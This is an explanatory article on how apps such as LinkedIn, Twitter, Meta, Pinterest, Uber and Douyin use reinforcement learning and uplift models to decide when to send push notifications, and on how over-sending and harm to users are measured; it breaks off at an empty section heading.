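# Reinforcement learning for notifications and recommendations: over-sending, user harm and testing before release

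## What a notification policy decides

A notification is a message that an app sends unasked to a person's device, as a push alert or as a badge, the small count on the app's icon. Social networks, news publishers, shops and learning apps use notifications to bring people back. *PushDualGen* (2026) reports that push notifications reach nearly one billion users of the Chinese video app Kuaishou. At that scale nobody picks the messages one by one, so the app relies on a send policy, a rule for deciding whether to send a candidate notification now. Engineers can write the rule by hand, or a system can learn it from records of how people responded to earlier messages.

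Several large platforms have learned their notification policies by reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make the series of decisions that earns the most total numerical reward. The method appeals to them because a notification has effects well after its delivery. A message can bring someone back this afternoon but also make them slightly more likely to ignore the next one or switch notifications off. Over-sending means sending messages whose later harm to the user or the channel outweighs their benefit.

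### One user, one day

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at LinkedIn that holds each user's non-urgent notifications in a separate queue. One user's queue might hold a former colleague's work anniversary, a summary of activity in a group, and a post that may interest her. Every few hours, a ranking model puts one candidate at the top of the queue, and the send policy either sends it or puts it back.

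At 8 a.m. the policy sends the user an anniversary notification. She taps it, looks around the app and leaves. At noon the top-ranked candidate is a group summary, but she was in the app four hours ago and may well return unprompted, so the policy waits. By 4 p.m. she has not come back, and the policy sends the summary. In the evening the top-ranked candidate is a notification about a post. The policy waits again because she has already had two notifications that day, even though this one expires at midnight. Each candidate stays valid for between a few hours and a few days, and when it expires, a separate rule either sends it or drops it.

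A system can delay these notifications only because they will still be useful later. A direct message from another person has to arrive at once, and a near-real-time notification is either sent or discarded, as Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. A newer LinkedIn system, described in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025), processes hundreds of candidates per user in scheduled cycles. In each cycle it either sends one candidate, as a push notification or a quieter badge, or sends nothing.

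A notification policy chooses an item, as a feed ranker does, but it also decides whether to send anything at all. Someone who opens a feed has asked to see something, so the ranker's job is to fill the screen. Someone who gets a push alert agreed at some point to receive notifications but is not asking for one now. The app also knows less about what that person wants. A search query makes the intent plain and browsing gives hints, whereas a push is largely guesswork, as Yan notes in *Push Notifications*, an overview for practitioners. Sending nothing is therefore sometimes the best option. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Should I send this notification?*, an account of a Twitter experiment, that most recommender systems do not have this option.

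The user can also turn notifications off. On Apple devices an app must get permission before it shows alerts, and the system prompts the user only the first time the app asks, according to Apple's *Asking permission to use notifications*. Android Developers' *Notification runtime permission* describes similar rules. Since Android 13, notifications from a newly installed app are off until the user allows them, and the user can see how many the app sends each day and revoke permission at any time. A user who has refused can change that choice in the settings, but the app cannot do it for them. Yan treats the loss of permission as permanent, which is the prudent assumption when designing a policy.

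### State, action, reward

Each of that Tuesday's decisions is hard to judge alone. If she opens the app on Wednesday morning, the visit may be partly due to the anniversary message, the group summary, or neither. This difficulty is Yuan and colleagues' main argument for reinforcement learning. They train the policy on the total reward that follows from a sequence of choices, rather than dividing the credit for each visit among messages. They model the problem as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for decisions in sequence.

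The *state* is the information the system has about the user and the candidate notification when it decides. At LinkedIn it includes the number of notifications sent in the past 24 hours, the badge count, the time of the last visit, the number of visits over the past week and the length of the queue. In principle the state should satisfy the Markov property, which means that, given the present state, earlier history does not help predict the next one. A state that left out the day's earlier messages would badly violate this property, because the policy could not distinguish a first message from a fifth.

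The *action* is send or wait. The *reward* is the number the system collects afterwards, and the designers choose what goes into it. Yuan and colleagues count one user visit before the next check as the reward. Prabhakar and colleagues use clicks, visits and a penalty for volume. The *policy* is a mapping from states to actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards from the present step t onwards:

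$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{H} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count relative to the present one, and H is the *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that the sum covers. Small differences in γ have a large effect. If the system checks every four hours and γ = 0.9, a visit a day from now counts for about 53% of a visit now, and a visit a week from now for about 1%. With γ = 0.99, the visit a week away counts for 66%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the true factor may be very close to 1, since a platform cares whether the person is still a user in a year, but that such a value is hard to measure or optimise. They claim only that any factor above zero is probably closer to the real goal than zero is.

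The horizon raises a similar difficulty because a person's use of an app, unlike a game, usually has no set end. Ocejo and colleagues cut each user's history into windows and add up rewards over a fixed number of steps after each decision. Training therefore doesn't account for anything that happens after the window closes. Yuan and colleagues, who trained and tested within a single week, say they lacked the resources to measure effects over about a year.

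These decisions are sequential because an action changes the next state. The four o'clock message affected more than the user's immediate response. It also raised the count of messages sent that day, which is partly why the policy waited in the evening.

### What a message adds

A person who clicks on a notification might have opened the app anyway. *Uplift* is the change in behaviour that a message causes, compared with not sending it. Meta (2022) defines it for Instagram as

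$$u_i = \Pr(\text{active}_i \mid do(\text{send})) - \Pr(\text{active}_i \mid do(\text{drop}))$$

where the "do" marks an intervention: the probability that user i is active if the system sends the message, minus the probability if it drops it.

The people most likely to click on a message aren't always the ones it affects most. In an invented example, one user opens the app on 90% of days with a message and 88% without, while another opens it on 30% of days with a message and 20% without. The first may well click more often, but the message adds two percentage points for that user and ten for the second. Instagram's engineers had this problem with a daily digest of stories. When they chose recipients by predicted clicks, a large portion of the digests went to fairly active people, many of whom would have seen the stories anyway. Because no one can observe the same person both with and without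 the same message, the engineers ran an experiment that dropped each eligible digest with 50% probability. They used the results to train a model that predicts uplift, the difference a digest makes. Choosing recipients by predicted uplift cut the volume substantially compared with the click model, with no decline in engagement.

LinkedIn's best system before reinforcement learning also used uplift, but divided it by the chance that the user would visit unprompted. In the example above, that gives about 0.02 for the first user and 0.5 for the second. The system sent a message when the ratio exceeded a threshold τ. Because uplift here covers only a short period after delivery, a message can score well and still do harm later. The threshold had to account for all later effects, and engineers set it by trying several values on live users, which took one to three weeks each time. Reinforcement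 learning instead estimates later effects from data, but only as far ahead as the discount factor and horizon allow.

A notification policy can learn *online*, by acting on live users and adjusting to their responses, or *offline*, by training on a fixed set of logs produced by another policy, called the logging policy. Yuan and colleagues chose offline learning because online training would have had high infrastructure costs, taken an unknown time to converge and put no limit on how bad the experience might become for users while the system was learning.

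Logs cover only what the logging policy did. Twitter's logs mostly came from a policy that sent every selected message up to a daily limit, and they did not record when the system chose not to send. LinkedIn avoided this problem with *exploration*, which means making some decisions at random to see what happens under choices the current policy would not make. For one week, LinkedIn ran the old policy on a small share of users but, with a small probability, chose at random whether to send or wait. Offline and online learning are not always clearly separate. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook push policy retrained every day on logs from people already exposed to it.

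### From rules to learned policies

The earliest policies were fixed rules. According to Yan, LinkedIn first filtered notifications about activity in a user's network with a hand-made score of how close the user was to the person who acted, and later trained a statistical model on the responses it had gathered. Later policies compared the predicted chance of an open with a cut-off. Twitter used a different cut-off for each of six types of user, and its engineers set the values through experiments so laborious that they rarely repeated them. Facebook filtered notifications on a weighted sum of predicted clicks and other interactions. For certain types of notification, Gauci and colleagues replaced that score with a policy that estimates the long-run value of sending and of dropping a notification, and sends it if the value of sending is higher by a large enough margin. LinkedIn had fully deployed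 its own reinforcement-learning policy by 2022.

*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent policy at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, that decides both whether to send a notification and when to check on the user again. Checking everyone at short fixed intervals wastes computing power, while long intervals miss good moments to send. In a 14-day randomised test against Douyin's previous system, which planned each person's delivery times before the day began, the new policy raised days of user activity by 0.28% and reduced the number of people revoking notification permission by 1.9%. Two weeks is a short time to test for fatigue, but the result is evidence that activity can rise without more people revoking permission.

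### What Facebook predicts

Companies seldom explain these systems to the people who receive the messages, though Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* (2025) is a partial exception. An event on Facebook generates a candidate notification. The system removes candidates that the user's settings rule out and applies what Meta calls integrity processes. Some notifications, such as comments on the user's own posts, then go straight to the notification tab inside Facebook. The system scores the rest, compares them with a set of predictions and decides whether to send each one to the tab. It then repeats the scoring and predictions to decide whether to push the notification to the device. The final ranking happens only when the user opens the tab.

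The predictions Meta lists include how likely the person is to click the push, open the app after receiving it, react to the underlying content, and want the notification at all. Two others concern disablement, which is when a user withdraws the app's permission to send notifications. One estimates the chance that the person will turn push off in general, and the other estimates the chance that this particular push will be the cause. So at least one very large system estimates the risk of disablement for each message.

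Meta says it predicts whether someone wants a notification from their past clicks on notifications of that type, the time since they were last active, the time since they last looked at their notifications, and the kind of device they use. None of these is a stated wish, so Meta is inferring what people want from their behaviour. The listed predictions also don't include what the person would do without a notification. The chance that someone opens the app after a notification therefore doesn't measure uplift, the increase caused by sending it, because it includes visits that would have happened anyway. Meta doesn't publish weights with the list, so an outsider cannot tell how many expected clicks outweigh a given risk that someone disables notifications.

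### Trust

Trust, in this setting, is the user's expectation that the next message will be worth the interruption. It matters because users have to look at the phone to find out whether a message is worth reading, and until then they can judge only by earlier messages from the same app.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013), a Microsoft Research paper that dates from 1999, proposed that a computer should announce an email only when the expected value of the alert exceeds the expected harm of the interruption. The value was measured against what would happen without the alert, so someone who checks their mail every few minutes gains almost nothing from an announcement, however important the email. The harm depended on what the person was doing, which the model inferred from their calendar, the sound in the office and their use of mouse and keyboard. The state features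 that Yuan and colleagues list describe the user's history with the app but not what the user is doing at the moment, so the harm of interrupting them can show up only indirectly, in later behaviour.

Some people have come to trust news alerts while others have lost trust in them. Weekly use has tripled in many countries over the last decade, according to the Reuters Institute's *Walking the notification tightrope* (2025). But 79% of respondents to the institute's survey received no news alerts in a typical week, and 43% of those had actively disabled them, as Cooban reported for CNN in *Phone users, bombarded by news alerts, are switching them off, study shows*. About a third of all respondents had therefore disabled alerts, because they received too many or did not find them useful.

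People's trust in notifications depends more on the whole series than on any single message. Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes models that favour whatever a person engaged with before, and so keep sending notifications about the same friend or the same kind of content. Each notification may have a good chance of a click, but together they can feel like spam and make people more likely to disable notifications altogether. The logs show when someone disables notifications, but someone who has stopped looking and left them on appears only as a series of unopened messages, which looks the same as a busy week.

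## Why a policy trained on engagement sends too much

The easiest thing to reward in a notification system is the next open. It appears in the log within hours and belongs to one message, so engineers can train on it without first working out what caused a visit. But a policy that earns reward only for the next open will send every message it can. Suppose the user would open the current candidate with probability p. Then

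$$E[\text{reward} \mid \text{send}] = p > 0, \qquad E[\text{reward} \mid \text{wait}] = 0$$

because nobody can open a message that the app never sent. Sending wins however small p is. O'Brien and colleagues make this argument about Twitter's push notifications, where it corresponds to a discount factor of zero.

A better click model doesn't stop the policy from sending. If it lowers the estimate of p from 2% to 0.2%, the estimate is still above zero, so the policy still sends the message. Rewarding visits instead of opens doesn't help much either. The policy then earns some reward for waiting, because people also visit unprompted, so it should send only when a message makes a visit more likely. But a message will seldom make someone less likely to visit in the next few hours. It nearly always makes a visit slightly more likely, so the policy nearly always sends. The harm comes later. *Nextdoor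 Notifications*, an engineering article by Jayasurya from the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, says that sending more can sharply raise engagement in the short term, but in the long term leads even the most interested users to unsubscribe or uninstall the app.

### When waiting pays

A policy has a reason to wait only if its reward includes something that sending now could destroy. Let d be the added chance that this message leads the user to disable notifications, and let V be the future opens the app would lose if that happened. Sending gains p opens now and loses dV on average later, so the policy should send only if

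$$p > dV$$

An invented user opens 0.1 notifications a day, or one every ten days. The candidate notification has a 2% chance of being opened (p = 0.02) and adds a 0.1% chance that the user disables notifications (d = 0.001). V depends on how the policy counts future opens.

| How later opens count | V | dV | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week, no discount | 0.7 | 0.0007 | Send |
| No end date, daily discount factor 0.99 | 10 | 0.01 | Send |
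| No end date, daily discount factor 0.999 | 100 | 0.1 | Wait |

The message and the user are the same in every row, but the decision flips at V = 20, which corresponds to a daily discount factor of 0.995. At that discount factor, an open about 138 days away counts half as much as one today, so the policy has to give weight to opens months away before the small risk of disablement outweighs a 2% chance of an open. With a one-week horizon, that risk would have to reach nearly 3% per message before the policy waited.

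The answer is just as sensitive to d. If the true risk is 0.01% rather than 0.1%, the policy should send even when V is 100. Disablement is so rare that telling these two risks apart takes a very large experiment. Meta's Facebook system predicts the chance that a particular push will lead the person to turn push off, which is close to d. Meta's *Instagram Notifications AI system* (2024) lists only one prediction, the chance of a click, though Meta presents the list as a selection.

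V also depends on what the policy will do later. If the invented user opens 2% of messages, 0.1 opens a day means five messages a day. If each carries the same 0.1% risk, the user has about a 0.5% chance each day of disabling notifications, whether or not the policy sends the current candidate. With a discount factor of 0.999, V then drops from 100 to about 17, dV falls below 0.02, and the policy sends after all. Holding back a message is worthwhile only if later ones will be better or less risky.

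Estimating future value from logs is difficult because the logged rewards also depend on the old policy's later decisions, good and bad. At Douyin, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the value of sending. The first learned directly from the rewards that followed each decision in the logs. The second used the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a decision equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best decision available next. In a live test, the gain in user activity from the first method spiked and then fell almost to zero, while the gain from the second rose and held. They think the old policy's poor decisions are the likely reason. The second method also reduced the share of users who got more than 30 pushes a day by 9.30%, and the share who got none by 4.06%. They give a single day as their main example of the period over which rewards add up,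 so the result supports estimating later value better, not using a longer period.

### Twitter's model of streaks

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a policy that would hold back some notifications because of their effect on later opens. Twitter's system periodically went through all users, ranked the available tweets for each one and picked the best. If the user was still under a daily limit, a filter then decided whether to send it. The engineers replaced the filter's hand-tuned cut-offs with ones calculated from a model of how people respond to a series of good or bad notifications.

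The model keeps a *streak* for each user, which is the number of notifications in a row that the user has opened or ignored. The streak is positive if the user opened them and negative if they ignored them. Someone who has opened the last three has a streak of 3. If they ignore the next one, the streak goes to −1, not 2.

To see whether streaks predict opens, the engineers split each user's history in half. The first half gave the user's ordinary open rate. In the second half they counted the opens at each streak value s, for each of six user types c, and divided by the number they would expect from those ordinary rates:

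$$f(c,s) = \frac{\text{opens observed at streak } s}{\text{opens expected from users' ordinary rates}}$$

A factor of 0.5 would mean that people on that streak open half as many notifications as usual. For all six types, open rates were higher than usual after a run of opens and lower after a run of ignored messages. The engineers also forced the factor to rise steadily with opens and fall steadily with ignored messages, partly because long runs of opens are rare and the data on them is noisy.

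The pattern doesn't prove that ignored messages cause people to ignore more. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of someone who ignores everything on weekdays and opens everything at weekends. That person would have long streaks of both kinds, and the streaks would predict opens without affecting them. Twitter's logs couldn't separate the two explanations, because the old policies had made no random decisions. The engineers therefore introduced a number κ (kappa), the fraction of the pattern they assumed to be causal, and shrank the factor accordingly:

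$$f_\kappa = 1 + \kappa\,(f - 1)$$

With f = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, a bad streak lowers the chance of an open by 10% instead of 50%. With κ = 0, streaks have no effect. The engineers couldn't estimate κ from the data, so they tried several values on live users.

The next step was to plan. Let q be the chance that the user opens the current candidate, given the streak. Let V₊ be the opens the model expects in future if the user opens it, V₋ if the user ignores it, and V₀ if the system sends nothing. Sending is better when

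$$q\,(1 + \gamma V_+) + (1-q)\,\gamma V_- > \gamma V_0$$

which rearranges to

$$q > \frac{\gamma\,(V_0 - V_-)}{1 + \gamma\,(V_+ - V_-)}$$

The top of the fraction is the future cost of an ignored message. The bottom is the benefit of an open over an ignored message, including the better streak that follows. If γ or κ is zero, the top is zero and the policy sends everything, as in the original argument. The engineers calculated the future values backwards from a distant horizon, found the lowest ranking score at which a message was worth sending for each user type and streak, and stored the results in a table. The calculation took a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

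The model doesn't include the chance that a user turns notifications off, so the policy holds back only because ignored messages make later ones less likely to be opened. The engineers also excluded anyone who had received very few notifications in the first half of the data, which removed new users and people the app couldn't reach. The streak doesn't change when the system sends nothing, so in the model a week without notifications doesn't help a user recover from a run of ignored messages.

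### What happened in 33 days

Twitter tested the planned policies on live users for 33 days, keeping each user in the same group throughout. Some groups also had a higher daily limit. The engineers reasoned that someone following a breaking story might want many notifications that day and few on other days, and that a good policy could distinguish those days without a tight cap. The table shows each group's change relative to the old cut-offs.

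| Policy | Daily limit | Messages sent | Open rate | Daily users | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | Unchanged | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% | +0.08% |
| Send everything | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +0.46% | 0.00% |
| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% | −0.08% |
| Planned, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% | +0.09% |
| Planned, κ = 0.4 | Unchanged | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% | +0.10% |
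| Planned, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% | +0.08% |

Every change in messages, open rate and daily users was statistically significant, but no change in reachability was. The best planned policy, with κ = 0.2, sent fewer messages than the old cut-offs, people opened a larger share of them, and slightly more people used Twitter each day. The other two planned policies sent even fewer messages but lost daily users. The engineers didn't test every combination of κ and daily limit, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from each.

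Sending everything gained more daily users than any planned policy at all three limits. For the group with the highest limit, multiplying the change in messages by the change in open rate gives about 5.6% more opens from 25% more messages, so the additional messages added opens at a little over a fifth of the usual rate. Anyone who opens a notification counts as a daily user that day. The number of daily users is therefore partly a measure of how much the app sends, and a company that chooses policies by this number alone will tend to choose the one that sends most.

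The test may also have been too short for the harm to show. In the invented example, waiting was the better choice only if the policy counted effects months ahead. Facebook analysts quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023) found that people who got fewer notifications used the app less at first but more after a year. The experiment also can't rule out that Twitter's additional messages did little lasting harm.

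The reachability results are inconclusive. Among the groups that received everything, reachability went from +0.08% to −0.08% as the limit rose, as would be expected if more messages led people to disable notifications. But sending everything under the old limit did as well on reachability as the planned policies. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the lack of statistical significance to how rarely people change the setting. The experiment could not distinguish a 0.08% loss from no loss, but if the loss were real and recurred every 33 days, it would add up to nearly 0.9% in a year.

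*Is now a good time?*, a poster by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues about the same work, adds one more policy and presents it as an improvement. This policy is the κ = 0.2 version, tuned to focus on the user types where the model performed well. It sent 17.95% more messages than the old cut-offs, moving most of the way back to sending everything, and its open rate was 13.22% lower. The poster gives the gain in daily users as 2.3%, which may be a misprint because it is more than four times any other gain in the table.

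### Visits that would have happened anyway

Miscounting the visits that messages cause can lead to over-sending even when the messages have no effect. Suppose someone opens an app once a day at a random time and never reacts to notifications. If the company credits a message with any visit in the four hours after delivery, one message a day will get credit for about a sixth of the visits, and six evenly spaced messages will get credit for all of them. The reports will attribute six times as many visits to notifications, though this person's behaviour hasn't changed.

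In *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reject rules of this kind, which credit a visit to the latest message or to all messages sent within a time window. Their model for LinkedIn instead estimates how long a person will take to visit in each situation. The method comes from medical statistics, where researchers often know only that a patient had not had a heart attack by the end of a study. Similarly, if a second notification arrives before the user visits, the log shows only that the first had not led to a visit by then. The model uses that partial information rather than counting the first message as a failure.

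The model uses these times to predict uplift, which LinkedIn calls the delta effect, over a period such as the next 24 hours. The prediction accounts for how long the user has gone without a visit or a new notification. Under the model's assumptions, the longer that gap, the less likely an unprompted visit becomes and the more a message adds. Sending only when the predicted uplift is large therefore spaces messages out. The estimate depends on how accurately the model predicts what people would do without a message. LinkedIn's engineers considered a controlled experiment impractical in many cases, partly because less active users take so long to visit.

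Instagram ran such an experiment before it replaced the click model for its daily story digests. People clicked on a much larger share of the digests that model selected, but clicks couldn't show who would have seen the stories anyway. Each digest took a fixed amount of computing, so Meta's engineers made the best use of a limited total by ranking all the digests by predicted uplift and sending from the top.

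In practice the digests arrive one at a time, so the system can't rank them all in advance. A fixed cut-off could replace the ranking, but the model's predictions drifted, and the number of messages drifted with them. The engineers therefore converted each prediction into its rank among recent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. To send 30% of digests, the system sends those that score at least 0.7. This improves the choice of who gets a digest, but someone still has to choose the percentage. If nearly everyone's short-term uplift is slightly positive, uplift alone is no reason to stop at 30% rather than 90%. Meta gives no figures for the cut in volume that followed and doesn't mention disablement.

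Pinterest used a simpler correction at first. Zhao, in *Notification Volume Optimization @ Pinterest*, a talk by one of its engineers, scores a message as

$$(1 - \text{chance of an unprompted visit}) \times \text{chance of a click}$$

Suppose a daily user has a 90% chance of visiting unprompted and a 10% chance of clicking, while an occasional user has a 30% chance of visiting unprompted and a 5% chance of clicking. The occasional user scores higher, 0.035 compared with 0.01, despite being half as likely to click. In Pinterest's data, people who had been active on about 4 to 15 of the past 28 days scored highest. People who had almost stopped visiting scored lower because they rarely clicked.

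Zhao thought the formula went too far, because notifications do still bring some very active people back. The formula also assumed that a second message in a week had the same effect as the first. The next version predicted a person's activity for each possible number of messages, and gave each additional message to whoever it predicted would respond most. Push volume fell by 5%, the share of pushes people clicked rose by 17%, and daily users rose by about 2% across the site. The same launch changed Pinterest's emails, so the rise in daily users can't all be attributed to pushes. Still, daily users rose at Pinterest while push volume fell, whereas at Twitter the largest gains in daily users came from the groups that received the most. Who gets the messages evidently matters as well as how many are sent.

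Confusion over credit can also distort companies' experiments. Pinterest's engineers often tested new recommendation methods that happened to send more messages. Activity usually went up, and Zhao says they couldn't tell whether better recommendations or more messages had caused the increase. A company that approves every change that raises activity will then gradually send more messages without anyone deciding to. Pinterest gave each user a weekly message budget so that engineers could compare two methods at the same volume.

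Scoring messages one at a time also adds repetitive notifications, such as several in a row about the same friend. To reduce these on Instagram, Meta lowered each candidate's score if it resembled recent notifications. If the penalty is 50% for the same author and 40% for the same kind of content, a candidate that repeats both keeps 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of its score. Meta says this significantly reduced the number of notifications and raised the share people clicked, which suggests that at least some of the volume was repetition the click model had not accounted for.

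### People who leave the data

A company's average open rate can rise when people disable notifications. Suppose 1,000 people receive the same messages. Half of them open 4% and the other half open 1%, so the average open rate is 2.5%. Over a year, 400 people in the second half disable notifications. The average among the remaining 600 is 3.5%, although the messages are no better and nobody is opening more of them. If the company trains its next policy only on people it can still reach, the training data will include few of the people the messages drove away.

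Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show how repeated retraining can make this worse. They studied prediction systems in general, not notifications. In their model, the number of users λ in group k changes each round according to

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)} \, \nu(R_k) + b_k$$

where R is the system's average error for the group, ν is the fraction of users who stay at that level of error, and b is the number of new arrivals. In one simulation, two groups started with 1,000 users each and the system served both about equally well. By chance, one group then lost slightly more users. The retrained system fitted the other group a little better, which drove away more of the first group, and after 500 rounds the first group had nearly vanished from the data.

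In that simulation either group could have shrunk. With notifications, the group that wants fewer messages is more likely to shrink, because only its members have a reason to turn them off. The users who remain will therefore tend to tolerate a high volume, and each new policy will learn from a more tolerant group than the last.

Tests on current users can mislead for a similar reason. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service with a steady flow of people joining and leaving. A new algorithm raises recommendation quality from 0.25 to about 0.44 for the smaller of two groups and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for the larger. In the first period, about 3% fewer people leave, so a short test would favour the change. The number of users stays above its old level until the seventh period but eventually settles about 3.5% below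 it, because the small loss in the larger group takes longer to build up. The numbers are invented, and Ma makes no claim about how often this happens, but the model shows that fewer departures during a test don't guarantee more users later.

When some users drop out of the data, analysts can still estimate a policy's value correctly if the recorded history fully explains who drops out. If dropping out also depends on something unrecorded that affects the outcome, the estimate can be wrong. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves this for policies evaluated on old logs, and points out that the data alone can't show which case applies. Irritation is probably an unrecorded factor of this kind, since an app records that someone received a third message about the same post, but not how annoying they found it.

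Wang and colleagues correct the error by giving more weight to records from people who resembled the dropouts but stayed. This estimates how well a policy would have done if nobody had dropped out. That suits a medical study that loses track of patients, but a company choosing a notification policy needs to count departures as a loss. The company usually knows when people disable notifications, so it can keep them in the training data and record no further opens for them. The policy can then learn how many opens are lost when people leave. The company can separately choose to add a penalty for each departure.

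### Several senders, one person

The break-even rule applies when the sender bears the whole loss if the user disables notifications, but in a large company each team often bears only part of it. For the invented user with V = 100, a message with a 2% chance of an open and a 0.1% risk of disablement wasn't worth sending. If ten teams share the channel equally and each counts only the opens of its own messages, V is 10 for each team. The expected loss is then 0.01, less than the expected gain of 0.02, so every team sends the message even though it fails the test for the company as a whole. The teams will therefore send too much even if they all have accurate models and a long horizon.

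Something like this happened at the food delivery service Uber Eats, where marketing, city operations and product teams all sent push notifications. *How Uber Optimizes the Timing of Push Notifications using ML and Linear Programming* (Uber, 2022) reports that volume grew to billions a month by the end of 2020, less than a year after marketing pushes began. People got notifications minutes or hours apart, often with conflicting messages. Staff tried to prevent clashes by hand, which could take 15 hours or more of each team member's week.

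Uber then routed the teams' pushes through one system, which holds them in an inbox for each user and plans up to a week of deliveries together. In early experiments, fewer people opted out, though Uber gives no figures. The system chose the schedule with the highest total score, and each push's score was the predicted chance of an order within 24 hours. The score didn't include the risk of an opt-out, which Uber said it hoped to add. Central control stopped the teams from competing for the same user, but the objective was still short-term, so Uber had to rely on frequency limits to prevent over-sending.

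Even a central system may not cover every message. Pinterest's weekly budget counted only recommendations, not messages from friends or legal notices, which Pinterest had to deliver regardless. But users see all of these as one stream from Pinterest, and if they turn off the channel because they get too many, they also lose the messages they wanted.

Sending too much can also harm other users. Zhao notes that when a company sends too much email, providers such as Gmail lower its reputation and become more likely to send its messages to spam. People who never complained may then stop seeing email they would have opened. A model that estimates each email's effect only on its recipient leaves out this harm.

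A person's attention is limited, but companies usually have no shared budget for it, and each decides on its own how many notifications to send. If someone starts ignoring their phone because a dozen apps send too much, each app bears only a small part of the loss it helped cause. An app that sends less can't stop the others from sending, and its own logs don't show how many other notifications its users received that day.

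## How harm to users is measured

Most companies measure harm from how people react to their messages. Turning notifications off is easy to interpret, but leaving a message unopened could mean many things. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of how people shape their recommendations, distinguishes behaviour that people intend as feedback from behaviour that they don't. People mark a post "Not interested" to tell the platform something, but they may follow an account either as feedback or just because they like it. The less a person intends an action as feedback, the more the company has to guess what it means.

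### Turning notifications off

A user turning off notifications is the most direct sign of harm in the logs. Zhang and colleagues cite a lower disablement rate as evidence for Douyin's new policy. Even a tiny risk adds up. If each message has a 0.01% chance of leading the recipient to turn off notifications, and people receive three a day, about 10% of them will have done so within a year.

Very intrusive notifications can quickly lead users to turn them off. In *The Implications of Mobile Notifications for User Experience*, Vihavainen and Väänänen-Vainio-Mattila studied 11 young adults in Finland who used Facebook for a month and then added an app called Socially. By default, Socially pushed friends' updates to the phone every half hour, with a knocking sound and a vibration. Six participants turned the notifications off within a week. A seventh turned them off by accident while changing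 another setting, which a log would have recorded in the same way as the six deliberate choices.

Disablement also doesn't show whether users wanted fewer messages, better ones or none at all. The Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications* describes a 2016 experiment in which 420 people installed a news app from CNN, BuzzFeed or E! News. The researchers randomly assigned both the app and whether each person should allow its notifications. About two weeks later, 30 people said they had turned notifications off. A third of them gave uninteresting or off-putting content as the reason, 30% mentioned the number or timing of messages, and 27% disliked notifications in general.

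The number of people who turned notifications off didn't differ between the experimental groups, although in just over a week CNN sent 44 notifications and E! News sent two. With only 30 cases spread over six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Unsubscribing from email is a deliberate refusal, but some people mark unwanted email as spam instead, so a company that counts only unsubscribes will miss these people. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends monitoring complaints, opt-outs, mutes, dismissals and the risk of uninstalling.

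### Unfollows and the choice of denominator

A user who unfollows a type of notification stops receiving that type but keeps the others. The company learns more about what the user disliked than it would if they had disabled all notifications, and it can still reach them. But the total number of unfollows depends heavily on how many notifications the company sends.

In LinkedIn's one-week test of its reinforcement-learning policy, unfollows fell by 4.37%, but notifications also fell by 3.49%, so unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop in unfollows, and a 4.53% rise in the click rate, mainly to the lower volume. Fewer unfollows are still good for users, but most of the improvement came from sending fewer notifications rather than from choosing better messages or moments.

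Dividing by the number of messages isn't always enough. In an invented example, a company sends ten messages to each of its 10,000 users. Its new policy stops messaging half of them and still sends ten to each of the others.

| Measure | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 100,000 | 50,000 | −50% |
| Unfollows | 200 | 150 | −25% |
| Unfollows per 1,000 messages | 2 | 3 | +50% |
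| Unfollows per 1,000 users | 20 | 15 | −25% |
| Unfollows per 1,000 users messaged | 20 | 30 | +50% |

The company could report either a 25% improvement per user or a 50% deterioration per message. The per-user figure shows that fewer people were annoyed overall. The per-message figure shows that the remaining messages went to people who were more likely to unfollow, but not that the policy made anything worse for them. The same 5,000 people might have accounted for 150 of the 200 unfollows under the old policy too, in which case the company stopped messaging the people who minded least. To find out, it would have to compare similar users under both policies.

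### Uninstalls and dismissals

Uninstalling an app is a stronger rejection than turning off its notifications, but it is weaker evidence about the notifications themselves. In the news experiment, 48 people uninstalled the app. The three most common reasons were not using or enjoying it (about 40%), issues with their phone or data plan, such as getting a new phone (38%), and disliking the content (23%). Too many notifications wasn't among them. These people had installed the app only because researchers asked them to, so they probably gave it up more readily than ordinary users would.

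Dismissing a notification, usually by swiping it away, is far more common and happens soon after delivery. The company learns how someone reacted to a particular message, but that person may have dismissed it because they had already got what they needed from it. In the news experiment, 40% of people who were supposed to receive CNN's notifications correctly answered all three questions about stories that only CNN had sent, compared with 20% of everyone else. A headline on the lock screen can evidently inform someone who never opens the app. BuzzFeed's notifications had no such effect, so companies can't assume that notifications have this benefit.

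Some recommender system datasets treat a skipped song as a sign of unwanted content. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) notes that such proxies may be insufficient and that many services already have separate controls for unwanted and harmful items. A notification menu could also have separate controls, so that users could report a distressing message differently from a dull one.

### Unopened messages

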